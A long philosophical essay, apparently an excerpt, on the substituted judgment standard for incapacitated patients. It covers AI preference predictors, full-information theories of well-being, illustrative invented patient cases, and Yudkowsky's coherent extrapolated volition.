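If questionnaire answers are not a sound test of relatives' accuracy, they are not a sound test of a preference predictor's accuracy either. Starke and colleagues conclude that their predictor can improve surrogates' decisions, but their results show only that it predicts survey answers better than partners do.

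Still, we can have evidence about a hypothetical decision that nobody can observe. Nobody can observe what an unstruck match would have done, but we can strike others from the same box. If a woman refuses ventilation when she first fills in a questionnaire, refuses again after a doctor has explained the prognosis, and refuses a year later in a different mood, her answers are very good evidence of what she would say in conditions that nobody arranged. The gap between the two kinds of preference is then mainly logical. It is also narrower on Barnbaum and Nagasawa's two-world repair, since the competent counterpart judges the actual patient's condition from outside, much as someone answering a questionnaire does.

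Broström and Johansson's conclusion applies only to the standard design, and they accept that other kinds of study could bear on surrogates' accuracy. The fourth step of their argument claims only a possibility. The retired nurse may have seen past her husband's mistake, but another wife who wrongly predicts "no" may be describing what she would want for herself, and the score alone cannot show which has happened.

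Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, argue that three objections based on empirical research give no reason to abandon the standard. Low accuracy scores would in any case be a stronger objection to using it as a tool than as a measure. If relatives often get the patient's decision wrong, they may need help or a different instruction, but the patient's decision could still be the right thing to aim at.

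### Comparing methods without an answer key

Earp and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to validate any method to everyone's satisfaction. Doctors often have no record of what the patient wanted and cannot ask her now. If they withhold treatment and she dies, they cannot ask her later. If she recovers, her illness may have changed the answer she would give. Switching to a best interests standard would not make it easier to know what she wanted, so Earp and colleagues recommend comparing the available methods.

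To compare relatives with software, they would keep the standard experiment, with carefully specified scenarios, and give both the same test. They would also study people who are about to lose capacity. The software would receive only data from before the loss, and researchers would compare its predictions with what these people said shortly before it and, where possible, after they recovered. This would at least test predictions about seriously ill people, for whom the question is no longer remote.

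Even a fair comparison on the same questionnaire can rank the methods wrongly. Suppose a hundred people answer yes or no about a treatment. Eighty give the answer they would give if well informed, and 20 give the opposite answer because of a factual mistake. The software correctly predicts the answers of 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. The relatives correctly predict 64 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, because they are thinking about what the person values and do not expect the mistake.

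| | Correct about the questionnaire answer | Correct about the informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 + 15 = 75 | 60 + 5 = 65 |
| Relatives | 64 + 4 = 68 | 64 + 16 = 80 |

The software predicts the questionnaire answers better than the relatives do, but it is much worse at predicting the informed choice. The numbers are invented, and real relatives may have no such insight. Researchers could find out whether they do by correcting participants' factual mistakes and giving them time to think before recording their answers. They could also ask again some weeks later to see whose answers change. This would make Broström and Johansson's third step a better experiment and give Earp and colleagues a ranking more relevant to the standard.

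Experiments that compare predictions with questionnaire answers cannot rank the methods for people whose choice is indeterminate, because their answers record only which way they leaned when asked. Repeated questioning might identify some of these people, and researchers could then report the predictions about them separately instead of counting those predictions as successes or failures.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

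Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor would be of little use even if it worked as its designers hope. It has to be accurate and to base its prediction on the patient's own beliefs and values, since that was supposed to be its advantage over a population-based predictor. Marchegiani considers both the case where the patient's emails and records contain evidence of what she would want and the case where they do not.

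If S's writings do contain evidence of what she would want, Marchegiani thinks the predictor is unnecessary, because her family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves. Suppose S once wrote to a friend, "if I ever end up like that, switch me off", after they watched a film about a man in a coma. Her husband would want to know when she wrote it, whether she was joking, and whether she ever said anything similar when she was serious. Fine-tuning discards most of this context and mixes the sentence in with everything else she wrote. Earp and colleagues proposed training the model repeatedly on the most significant texts, but Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which texts are significant can read them instead.

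If there is no such evidence, the predictor is unhelpful. The model will still produce an answer, but it will base it on patterns in the general text on which it was first trained. The answer might be right, but it would be a population-based prediction, and a misleading one because it would sound like S. A family in distress could easily take the familiar tone as a sign that the answer reflected her own views.

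Marchegiani's alternative is a *patient preference retriever*, which would search S's messages and records for passages that bear on the decision. It would show them word for word with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Her relatives and doctors would then interpret them. The retriever would not predict S's choice, and it could return no passages, in which case the family would know that they had no written evidence to go on.

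The dilemma is less decisive when the evidence is spread across many messages. S might never have written about medical treatment, but have complained for years about people fussing over her, left a comfortable job because her manager checked everything she did, and nursed a grandmother whom she visited long after the rest of the family had given up. Her husband would learn little from any single message, and a search for passages about treatment might miss all of them. Someone who knew her well would draw on the whole pattern, and in principle a model could too. Marchegiani points out that the model's answer would not show whether it had used this evidence about S or fallen back on general patterns. Developers could test whether the emails contribute anything by giving the models of many competent volunteers somebody else's emails and checking whether the predictions get worse.

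Even if they did get worse, and the model really was using S's own writing, it would still have to produce an answer when her reasons for and against being kept alive were evenly balanced. A retriever would show messages on both sides to her family. A language model might answer that she would want treatment stopped, then give the opposite answer when a doctor phrased the question more politely. Sharadin warned that such irrelevant changes often affect what these models produce. Earp and colleagues hope to reduce this instability by combining the answers to many versions of the prompt, but that could give the family the same reply every time even though S had no settled preference.

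## From competent selves to fully informed selves

The man who wanted CPR because it nearly always works on television was competent, but he was wrong about the survival rate. A doctor could correct that one mistake by telling him the real figure. Several philosophers have asked what a person would want if he knew every relevant fact and reasoned flawlessly. They wanted to explain what makes something good for anyone, not specifically for incapacitated patients, and they proposed that what is good for a person is what he would want under these ideal conditions. These proposals are called *full-information theories*.

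Full-information theories start from the observation that people can get what they want and be no better off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why she should take an interest in her own good if it has nothing to do with what she wants. Full-information theories keep her good connected to her wants by appealing to what she would want if she knew how the marriage would turn out.

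Competent people sometimes choose what is worse for them, and under the substituted judgment standard a surrogate should choose what the patient would choose if competent, even when it is worse for her. But what she would want if fully informed is supposed to identify what is good for her. A surrogate who follows those wishes is therefore applying a version of the best interests standard that defines the patient's interests by her own informed desires.

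Full information also seems to solve a problem that Ruth's sister had. The sister had to decide what the imagined Ruth believed about dialysis, because there are countless ways to be partly informed. If there is only one way to know everything, as there appears to be, then specifying that Ruth is fully informed would settle all her beliefs.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly thinks about the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect what he wants. No therapist approves or disapproves of his desires. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would die out. The relevant facts are limited to those available at the time, roughly what current science accepts together with whatever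 publicly accessible evidence supports.

The repetition matters because Brandt thought that many desires come from conditioning, which a single reminder may not undo. A man who panicked under an anaesthetic mask as a boy might still refuse oxygen masks, even though he knows that they will not suffocate him. His aversion passes Brandt's test if it would never fade, however often he pictured this fact clearly when a nurse brought him a mask. Brandt accepted that such an aversion passes, since facts and logic would then have influenced the man's desires as much as they could.

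J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the facts do not determine how a person represents them. The man who overestimates CPR could learn the survival rate from a table of figures, from a film of a doctor breaking an old woman's ribs, or from a photograph of a survivor holding his granddaughter. All three could be accurate, but the film might put him off CPR and the photograph might make him want it. Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't help to choose between the film and the photograph, because both are vivid. Showing him everything would not settle the matter either, because his preference might depend on how often he saw each one and which he saw last.

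Vividly imagining something can also change a desire without exposing any mistake in it. Allan Gibbard worried that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside other people's bodies might be unable to eat in company. That would not show that anything was wrong with wanting to have dinner with friends.

### Railton's adviser and the conditional fallacy

In Peter Railton's account (1986), the informed self gives advice. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill, and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body and his situation would want him to drink clear fluids. Drinking them is therefore good for him, even though he doesn't want to. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states the general rule: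 something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

It would be good for the actual Lonnie to ask a doctor why he feels ill. A fully informed Lonnie would not want to ask, because he would already know. A simpler rule, that what is good for Lonnie is whatever he would want for himself if he were fully informed, therefore wrongly implies that asking the doctor would do him no good.

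In 1978 Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*. Someone commits it by defining a claim *p* as "if A were true, C would be true" when A's being true could change whether *p* is true. Here *p* is the claim that Lonnie would benefit from asking, and A is the claim that he is fully informed. Being fully informed would remove the benefit. Waking Brother Fox to judge his own unconsciousness causes the same problem.

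Railton's rule avoids the fallacy because the informed Lonnie's wish is about the actual, ignorant Lonnie. The informed Lonnie knows that the actual Lonnie needs to ask a doctor, so he wants him to ask. Barnbaum and Nagasawa's two-world repair has the same structure.

Michael Smith also defends an advice model, which he illustrates with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and longs to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational version of the player would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player did the same, he might get close enough to hit his opponent. A fully rational adviser would take his anger into account and tell him to leave the court.

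Shemmer finds a limit in Railton's wording. The informed self cannot want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, and whether a desire would be irrational depends on how I could acquire it. So what the informed self can reasonably want me to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. This wording is awkward to apply to an unconscious patient, who cannot take in information or acquire a desire. Her surrogate would have to drop the second "want" and ask only what her informed self would want the doctors to do.

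### Whether all informed selves would agree

Railton's adviser starts from the desires of the person he advises, so two patients with the same illness and prognosis could receive opposite advice. Smith made a stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that fully rational agents would all converge on the same desires about what anyone should do in given circumstances. This doesn't require everybody to choose the same dinner, because a person's tastes can be part of the circumstances. But every fully rational adviser who knew all the circumstances would recommend the same thing.

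Smith argued that people already assume this. Two relatives who disagree about whether there is reason to continue treatment think they are contradicting each other, but they would not be if each were only reporting what her own idealised self would want. He also pointed out that moral argument often brings people to agree. He accepted that convergence could fail, and thought that there would then be no facts about what anyone has reason to do.

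If Smith is right, John Storar's surrogate does not need to imagine a competent Storar with values of his own, because any fully rational adviser who understood the actual Storar's fears and pleasures would give the same answer. However, the claim is very hard to test. Dying patients who understand their situation well still disagree about how much treatment is worth having. Smith can reply that none of them is fully rational, but neither were the people whose arguments ended in agreement, so neither the disagreement nor the agreement shows how fully rational agents would behave.

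### Lives that one person cannot combine

Medical decisions can commit a patient to very different lives. To compare them, she seems to need to know what it would be like to live each one, as well as the facts about it. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, writes that we have an ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which we could make this comparison, informed about all our possible lives at once. Rosati doubts that anyone could occupy this point of view.

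Her reasons, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, come from the difference between lives and flavours. Someone can try liquorice ice cream, then peach, and say which they prefer, because neither flavour changes the tastes they use to judge the other. But to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to other people from the inside, a person needs sensibilities that a life of resolute obtuseness would stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change her psychology so completely between them that she might have no settled personality left with which to prefer either.

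Rosati also argues that such an adviser might have no authority. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathise with them to understand how this hurts them. But if the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

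Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how the adviser could learn about the lives. She could hear reports of them, but a report may not convey what a life is like to someone who has experienced nothing similar. She could live them one after another, but she would bring her memories of earlier lives into later ones. Life in an Amish community, for instance, is different for someone who has never known any other life than for someone who remembers twenty years in New York. Alternatively, she could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end.

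Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), adds that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A first love or a hard-won skill may matter to someone partly because she has only one life and doesn't know how it will turn out. An adviser who has lived a thousand lives may no longer be able to care about such things in the same way.

Sobel also worried that the adviser might see the actual person's limited life much as many healthy people see life with severe brain damage, and think that the actual person would be better off dead. A surrogate should be especially wary of this. A fully informed Ruth could know every fact about life after a stroke and still undervalue an afternoon with the radio on, because she is comparing it with lives that the actual Ruth cannot have.

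### Two orders of learning

Nora, an invented patient, is 38 and plays the cello in an orchestra. A brain tumour has left her too confused to make decisions, and the surgery cannot wait. A limited operation would restore her competence and leave her musical hearing intact, but she would probably live only another eight years. A more extensive operation would give her about forty years, but music would sound like noise to her for the rest of her life. Her brother wants to know which operation a fully informed Nora would want for her.

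The informed Nora learns what both lives are like by living them, one after the other, and remembers the first during the second.

In one order, she lives the eight musical years first. She plays better than ever and hardly thinks about what else she might have done. Then she lives the forty years without music. She marries and has children, but she remembers exactly what she has lost and feels like a visitor in her own home. Afterwards, she advises the limited operation.

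In the other order, she lives the forty years first. She misses the cello badly at first, but gradually becomes absorbed in her children and thinks of music as something from her youth. She then lives the eight musical years, in which she plays well but grieves throughout for the children who will never be born in that life. She advises the extensive operation.

Suppose that she gives each life a mark out of ten.

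| Order in which she lives them | Eight years with music | Forty years without music | Operation she advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical life first | 9 | 5 | Limited |
| Long life first | 5 | 8 | Extensive |

Both versions of Nora end up knowing what it is like to live each life, so her brother cannot break the tie by giving her more facts. "Fully informed" is therefore as incomplete a description as "competent". If nothing makes one order more faithful to the actual Nora than the other, then on Lewis's rule it is false that her informed self would advise the limited operation and also false that she would advise the extensive one. Under supervaluation, both claims are indeterminate.

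Her brother might object that the musical life should come first because it continues the one the actual Nora has led as a cellist. But this favours whatever life a person already has. By the same reasoning, if a woman had spent twenty years in a miserable job, her informed self should begin with more of it, even though full information was supposed to correct for that sort of habituation.

Averaging the two orders gives 7 for the musical life and 6.5 for the long one, so the limited operation would win narrowly. This assumes a point means the same to both versions of Nora. Rosati cites Gibbard for the view that the problem of comparing satisfaction between people arises just as much within a single person. If the Nora who begins with the long life scores more strictly, so that each of her points should count one and a half times, the totals become 16.5 for the musical life (9 + 1.5 × 5)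 and 17 for the long one (5 + 1.5 × 8), and the extensive operation wins. Comparing more lives also means averaging many more orders, with 3,628,800 possible orders for ten lives.

Sobel's idea of temporary forgetting would keep the first life from affecting how the informed Nora experiences the second. She would live both the musical life and the long life as if each were her only one, and would recover both sets of memories at the end. But someone still has to weigh those memories. The musician at the end of her eight years is impatient and ambitious, while the mother at the end of her forty is patient and rather sentimental. Each would remember the other's life without fully understanding it. If the adviser has the musician's temperament, she may favour the limited operation, and if she has the mother's, she may favour the extensive one. A temperament midway between the two belongs to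 neither woman, and Nora's brother would have to explain why the choice should depend on it.

### Replies to the objections

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the person's options. A more modest theory could require the adviser to know only what the actual person is capable of knowing, and Norlin suggests Rosati might accept it.

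This would help with the chameleon problem, since the modest adviser never has to understand a life that is beyond the person she advises. It doesn't help with Nora, who could easily imagine both of her lives in some detail and could still do so in either order. It also gives up the advantage of full information, which is that there may be only one way to know everything. Nora could know as much as she can in many different ways, so her brother would again have to choose among them.

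*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* avoids the problem of the order of learning. It argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. On this view, Nora does not need an adviser who has lived both lives. Her musical self gives the musical life 9, her other self gives the long life 8, and neither has memories of the alternative. But then no single person prefers one life to the other, and the paper accepts that preferences over two lives do not determine which is better. Her brother would still need a common scale, because a 9 from the musician may be worth less than an 8 from the mother.

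Other replies concern the adviser's authority. Rosati complains that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. The tactless woman may already want to be kinder, which would give her a reason to listen to the empathetic adviser. Rosati also defends the principle that something can be intrinsically good for a person only if she can care about it, which Sarch (2010) rejects. If Sarch is right, the adviser may recommend things that the actual person could never care about. Neither reply shows which adviser Nora's brother should consult, since Nora's two advisers are equally well informed and she could care about either life.

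Despite these objections, full information can rule out some options even when it cannot rank the rest. If a third operation would give Nora two years of constant pain and no music, she would reject it in either order, with or without forgetting. On a supervaluationist account, it is then true that her informed self would advise against it.

### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asked a more basic question in his 2005 article *Why Idealize?* People often have a good reason to prefer judgments made under better conditions. Someone who wants to know the time asks a person with good eyesight and a reliable watch, because that person's belief is likely to match the actual time, which doesn't depend on what anybody believes. Someone who thought that treatments were good or bad independently of anyone's desires could give the same reason for consulting an informed patient, who would be better able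 to tell the good treatments from the bad.

Full-information theorists cannot give this reason, because they think that the informed desire makes the treatment good. *Against Utilitarianism* quotes a passage that draws the same contrast, saying that typical idealisers think the relevant response constitutes the fact rather than tracks an independent one. Enoch concluded that they must explain in some other way why they don't simply use people's actual desires. He suspected that they idealise to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to call the doomed marriage good for the woman who wants it.

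Sobel explains why information matters by imagining that he has never tried pineapple but would love its taste. Any attitude he now has towards eating pineapple is a response to what he supposes it is like. If his attitudes are to determine what is good for him, they should be responses to the real taste. Information gives him a more accurate idea of what he is choosing, even if there is no independent truth about whether pineapple is good.

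This answers Enoch, but it justifies only part of what idealisers usually want. It explains why Ruth's sister should correct the neighbour's story about dialysis, since if Ruth believes that story, she is refusing something the doctors are not offering. It does not explain why the imagined Ruth should also be calmer, more imaginative or more consistent than the real one, and it does not require her to experience lives she could not have. Nora's case remains a problem, because her brother needs to know her attitude to two lives the surgeons can give her.

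### Extrapolated volition

The idea entered the study of artificial intelligence through *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed what to do with a machine far more capable than people. Yudkowsky doubted that its programmers should write their own moral principles into it, because they might be wrong. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would wish for if people had more knowledge and quicker minds, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they converge and do not interfere with one another.

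In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Other cases require more than supplying one missing fact. Fred decides to kill Steve and believes he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he thinks hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the machine extrapolated a Fred with less hatred, that Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

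Yudkowsky gave names to three things that can go wrong in an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want. The machine may find, for example, that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred got the banana he would not want it, and if he did not get it he would complain.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

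Muddle resembles the self-negating preferences that Wilkinson and colleagues describe in children, who may grow up to regret whichever option their parents chose. Spread combines two of the ways a surrogate can fail to get an answer. Yudkowsky uses the word when the outcome depends on quantum chance, on facts nobody knows, or on a calculation nobody could finish. If it depends on quantum chance, there may be no fact about what Fred would want, while in the other two cases there may be one that nobody has discovered.

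Yudkowsky thought that people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolation and too fond of interfering in others' lives in the name of helping them. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helper should defer to him. An incapacitated patient cannot disagree, so her surrogate lacks this check and has even more reason to stay close to what she would readily have accepted.

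The proposal is also hard to apply to people who have never been competent or no longer are. Yudkowsky thinks that extrapolating the wishes of infants, people with brain damage or people with Alzheimer's disease from those individuals alone might yield someone who did not want rescuing in any sense that other people would recognise. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult. He took this as one reason to extrapolate humanity as a whole and let the result determine how to treat such people. Applied to Storar, this approach would decide what others owe him without establishing what he would have chosen.

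### When the extrapolations diverge

People's extrapolated wishes may conflict, and extrapolating a single person's wishes may give several different results. Yudkowsky did not want to settle this by simple majority vote. A weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. He also thought preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand, the machine should not encourage everyone to eat it, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Two days after drafting these rules, he came to see them as features of a pleasant world to live in that perhaps did not belong in the machine's starting instructions.

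If the future is open because people have not yet decided, the machine should keep the options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be nothing humanity could be said to want. The programmers could try a few other definitions of "want", for instance by extrapolating further or changing the order of two steps, as long as they did not force an agreement that wasn't there. If those definitions didn't work either, the project should fail.

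Nora's two orders of learning would count as spread in this scheme, so the machine would not choose between her operations. But her brother cannot halt the tumour while he waits for a better definition. Waiting also has consequences for her, and her informed selves might disagree about them. The instruction not to guess works best when it is safe to leave things as they are.

Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would reduce disagreement, because many quarrels rest on factual errors or careless thinking. But the forum post *CEV* argues that the more we extrapolate, the harder it becomes to find agreement, because people's ideas of who they wish they were differ widely. One commenter would prefer to find humanity's common wishes first and then extrapolate those. Nobody has been able to carry out either procedure, but smaller cases suggest that extrapolation can both reduce and increase disagreement.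 If two sisters disagree about dialysis because one of them believes what the neighbour told her, they will probably agree once she learns the facts. Nora's two selves, however, disagree because of everything they have learned.

### Choosing the idealisation

A person's idealised self can settle what is good for her only if something settles how to idealise her. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that nothing does. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written into a particular slot in its design. One could make this robot as clever and well informed as one liked and check that its goal had stayed the same. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. There is therefore no independent list of a person's true values against which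 to check the result.

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify one procedure over another.

The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person's own attitudes are. Full information is the obvious candidate, but if the facts we know now cannot tell us what to want for its own sake, he sees no reason to expect that more facts will. Learning some facts may also seem to corrupt us rather than give us insight. He imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist thinks it would brainwash her, but afterwards she thinks it opened her eyes. We cannot decide whether her idealised self has read the novel by asking which view is correct, because on this theory her idealised self determines what is correct.

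The second way is to let her actual attitudes determine the procedure. She may trust decisions she makes calmly, for instance, or wish that she were less spiteful. But people are as divided about how to improve themselves as about everything else, and they can be mistaken about it. If we treat a person's present opinion about idealisation as final, someone who wants to keep her prejudices and never learn anything new will have an idealised self as ignorant as she is.

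The third option is to let her idealised attitudes choose the procedure. This is circular, because it requires an idealised self before anyone has said how to construct one. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips may approve of the brainwashing. Adding supervisors only postpones the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years and check each other's reasoning, he can still ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

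He also doubts that the question always makes sense. "If I were an egg, would I be rotten?" has no answer, even if some egg is the most similar to him. An owner deciding whether to have her dog put down could imagine the nearest superintelligent being that had once been the dog, but she would have little reason to follow its advice. Carlsmith asks what makes human beings different. This is hardest to answer for someone like Storar, whose competent counterpart also has to acquire almost everything he judges with.

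Carlsmith still sees a use for idealisation. Different procedures may agree. Even if they don't, hardly any idealised version of him that he could take seriously would devote itself to eating as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that doing this would be a mistake. He recommends treating the many possible idealised selves as advisers without the final say. A person must decide for herself which to trust, even if that decision helps to create her values rather than discover them.

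An incapacitated patient can no longer make that decision. If Nora were competent, she could hear from both of her informed selves and make her own commitment to one life or the other. When her brother chooses for her, he settles a question that her own attitudes left open, so even if he chooses well, he cannot claim to be only reporting what a better-informed Nora would choose.

Some AI researchers are looking for alternatives to relying on people's preferences, whether actual or improved. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2025 paper in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that an AI system should match human preferences and propose that the people affected negotiate standards for it. Kazeev and Phan also reject that assumption, but they distrust negotiation because the parties may hold destructive values. They would require every system to be competent, accurate,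 honest and law-abiding, and let it adapt to different people's values only within those limits. They think it is better to ask what someone would prefer if one of her beliefs turned out to be false than to ask what she prefers now, but that an AI system's accuracy should not depend on anyone's preferences. Yet they defend their requirements as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, so they too appeal to wishes under improved conditions.

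## Ways of deciding that do not need a determinate answer

Ruth's sister and Nora's brother both wanted to know what someone would choose, and in each case there may be no fact about this. How much that matters depends on why they wanted to know. If a hypothetical choice had the authority of a real one, a surrogate who could not find it would be acting without permission. But if it was only a guide to something else, such as what the patient cared about, the surrogate might be able to learn that directly.

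### Why people respect choices

Broström and Johansson test the argument from self-determination by listing the reasons for letting competent people decide and checking whether each applies to a decision nobody has made. Brother Fox's case has already ruled out two of these reasons, the pleasure of choosing and the practice it gives in making decisions, but others look stronger.

People usually know more than anyone else about their own experiences and tastes, so their decisions tend to be good for them. This is a reason to ask a patient what she wants, but a much weaker reason to guess what she would have said, because the guess relies on the surrogate's knowledge instead of hers. Similarly, someone without a thermometer gains nothing by estimating what one would show instead of estimating the temperature. Broström and Johansson allow that guessing the patient's choice might still be the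 best way to serve her interests, but that claim would need separate support.

It may also be good for people to be responsible for how their lives go. But nobody becomes responsible for a decision just because she would have made it. If Ruth's sister refuses dialysis on Ruth's behalf, the sister is responsible for the refusal, however well she has guessed what Ruth would want.

Some people think that making one's own decisions is good in itself, so a surrogate who follows the hypothetical choice might preserve a lesser version of that good. Broström and Johansson reply that coming close to something good can have no value, as with singing that is almost in tune. They add that if a doctor treated a competent patient as she would have chosen, without asking her, we would call it paternalism, not a slightly weaker form of respect. This second argument is less convincing, because the doctor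 wrongs the competent patient by ignoring a choice she could have made, whereas an unconscious patient cannot make one.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall offers a different reason why we must respect other people's choices, whether or not the choices do them any good. He thinks free and rational agents have the authority to make demands on one another, but an unconscious patient makes no demands. Broström and Johansson leave open whether Darwall's account could be extended to her, but say this would need its own argument.

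Phillips and Wendler agree that surrogates cannot preserve the part of autonomy they call liberty, which is freedom from interference with one's choices. Paramedics who find an unconscious man at the roadside could avoid interfering with him by leaving him there, but that would hardly respect his liberty. Phillips and Wendler think another part of autonomy survives, because other people can still help a patient's life follow her own values and plans. On this view, the surrogate needs to know what the patient valued, which is a fact about her actual life.

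### Choosing a hymn

People let a couple choose the music for their own wedding because the couple have a right to decide. A family who choose a funeral hymn because the dead woman would have picked it are instead honouring her, according to Broström and Johansson, and surrogates may be doing something similar. A surrogate who tries to work out what this particular patient would have decided shows that she sees the patient as a distinct person. Broström and Johansson also suggest that close relationships may involve a tacit understanding that people will go on treating each other as decision-makers, at least for a while, after one of them loses the ability to decide.

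Both suggestions permit a less demanding standard. A surrogate who wants to show respect needs good reasons for her judgment, but she still shows respect if that judgment turns out to be slightly wrong. She may only need to avoid a decision that the patient would never have made.

This looser standard still uses a counterfactual, but only to rule out options, so it handles ties well. The man of eighty accepts a feeding tube in one nearest world and refuses it in another. It is therefore not true that he would accept it, nor that he would refuse it, and his surrogate may do either. A devout Jehovah's Witness refuses blood in all the nearest worlds, so her surrogate must refuse it too.

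Broström and Johansson present these ideas as sketches that might not survive closer examination. The main difficulty is that dialysis would take up twelve hours of Ruth's week and might frighten her, whereas a wrong hymn hurts nobody. Her sister could not justify frightening Ruth just by calling the treatment a tribute to the woman she used to be.

### Best interests as the fallback

A surrogate who falls back on best interests has to find out the prognosis, how unpleasant the treatment will be, and what the patient can still enjoy. Ruth's sister has to consider whether giving Ruth more time with the radio and her family is worth the hours on a machine whose purpose Ruth cannot understand. Nobody knows how Ruth will react to the machine, so the best plan is probably a trial that the doctors will stop if it distresses her.

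Ties are harmless here too. If two treatments are equally good for Ruth, her sister does nothing wrong by choosing either.

The sister still relies on counterfactuals, such as how long Ruth would live without dialysis, but these are about Ruth's body, and doctors have evidence from similar patients. If the sister defines Ruth's interests as whatever Ruth would want if fully informed, she again relies on the troublesome kind of counterfactual, which is about Ruth's preferences. Sim and Wrigley warn that if a person's best interests are nothing more than her preferences, the best-interests standard becomes the same as substituted judgment.

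To keep surrogates from judging a patient's best interests by their own values, Broström and Johansson suggest using substituted judgment as a way to find out what is best for the patient. The right decision would be the one that is best for Ruth, but doctors would tell her sister to ask what Ruth would have decided, because asking this would make her more likely to remember what was distinctive about Ruth. The question could be useful even if it had no answer, since in looking for one the sister would remember how much Ruth hated being a nuisance and how she had loved running the school. Broström and Johansson leave open the empirical question of whether surrogates make better decisions this way.

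### The life she led and the life she valued

Daniel Brudney, the ethicist who compared the two Jehovah's Witnesses, thinks a surrogate should try to continue the life the patient led. As Phillips and Wendler describe his *authentic life* approach, the surrogate must find out how the patient lived and what she believed, and choose care that departs from that life as little as possible. Brudney still asks the counterfactual question of what the patient would choose, but for a different reason, which is that following the answer keeps her life coherent.

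He also gives continuity less weight, because a life can be authentic and still rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning. The patient's best interests, and sometimes her family's interests, may therefore outweigh it. If it is indeterminate what she would choose, the surrogate can decide on those grounds.

Phillips and Wendler object that some patients regretted parts of the lives they led. They describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions and ignored their interests. Afterwards he always apologised and wished he had controlled his anger. A surrogate who continued his pattern of decisions would ignore his family's interests again, and Phillips and Wendler see little or no value in that.

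On their own *endorsed life* approach, the surrogate chooses whichever option best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. The surrogate needs to know both the patient's habits and preferences and how she regarded them. If the patient who avoided needles did so because his religion taught that injections violate something sacred, his surrogate has a strong reason to decline the antibiotics. If he thought his fear was baseless and regretted it, his surrogate may accept them.

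The two approaches also treat Ruth differently. She spent most of her life letting other people decide for her, and a surrogate who wanted to continue that life might leave the decision unmade until it was too late for dialysis. But suppose Ruth was ashamed of her indecision and often said she had only been herself while she ran the school. On the endorsed life approach, her sister should disregard the indecision and consider what Ruth cared about at the end of her competent life. Phillips and Wendler give priority to a patient's latest values and exclude any she is known to have abandoned.

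Ruth's values still do not determine what she would choose, because her love for her family and her dread of being a nuisance favour opposite choices. Phillips and Wendler expect this, and point out that people's values seldom determine which restaurant they choose or which socks they put on, and that there is no point in predicting which socks an incapacitated patient would have picked. If several treatments fit equally well with the life she endorsed, none of them is the single correct choice.

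This is right about a real tie, but a choice about dialysis matters far more than a choice between socks. When Ruth's values don't settle the choice, her sister still has good reasons to care which option she chooses, such as how much the sessions would distress Ruth. The endorsed life approach doesn't have to supply those reasons, but it needs another standard for the cases it leaves open.

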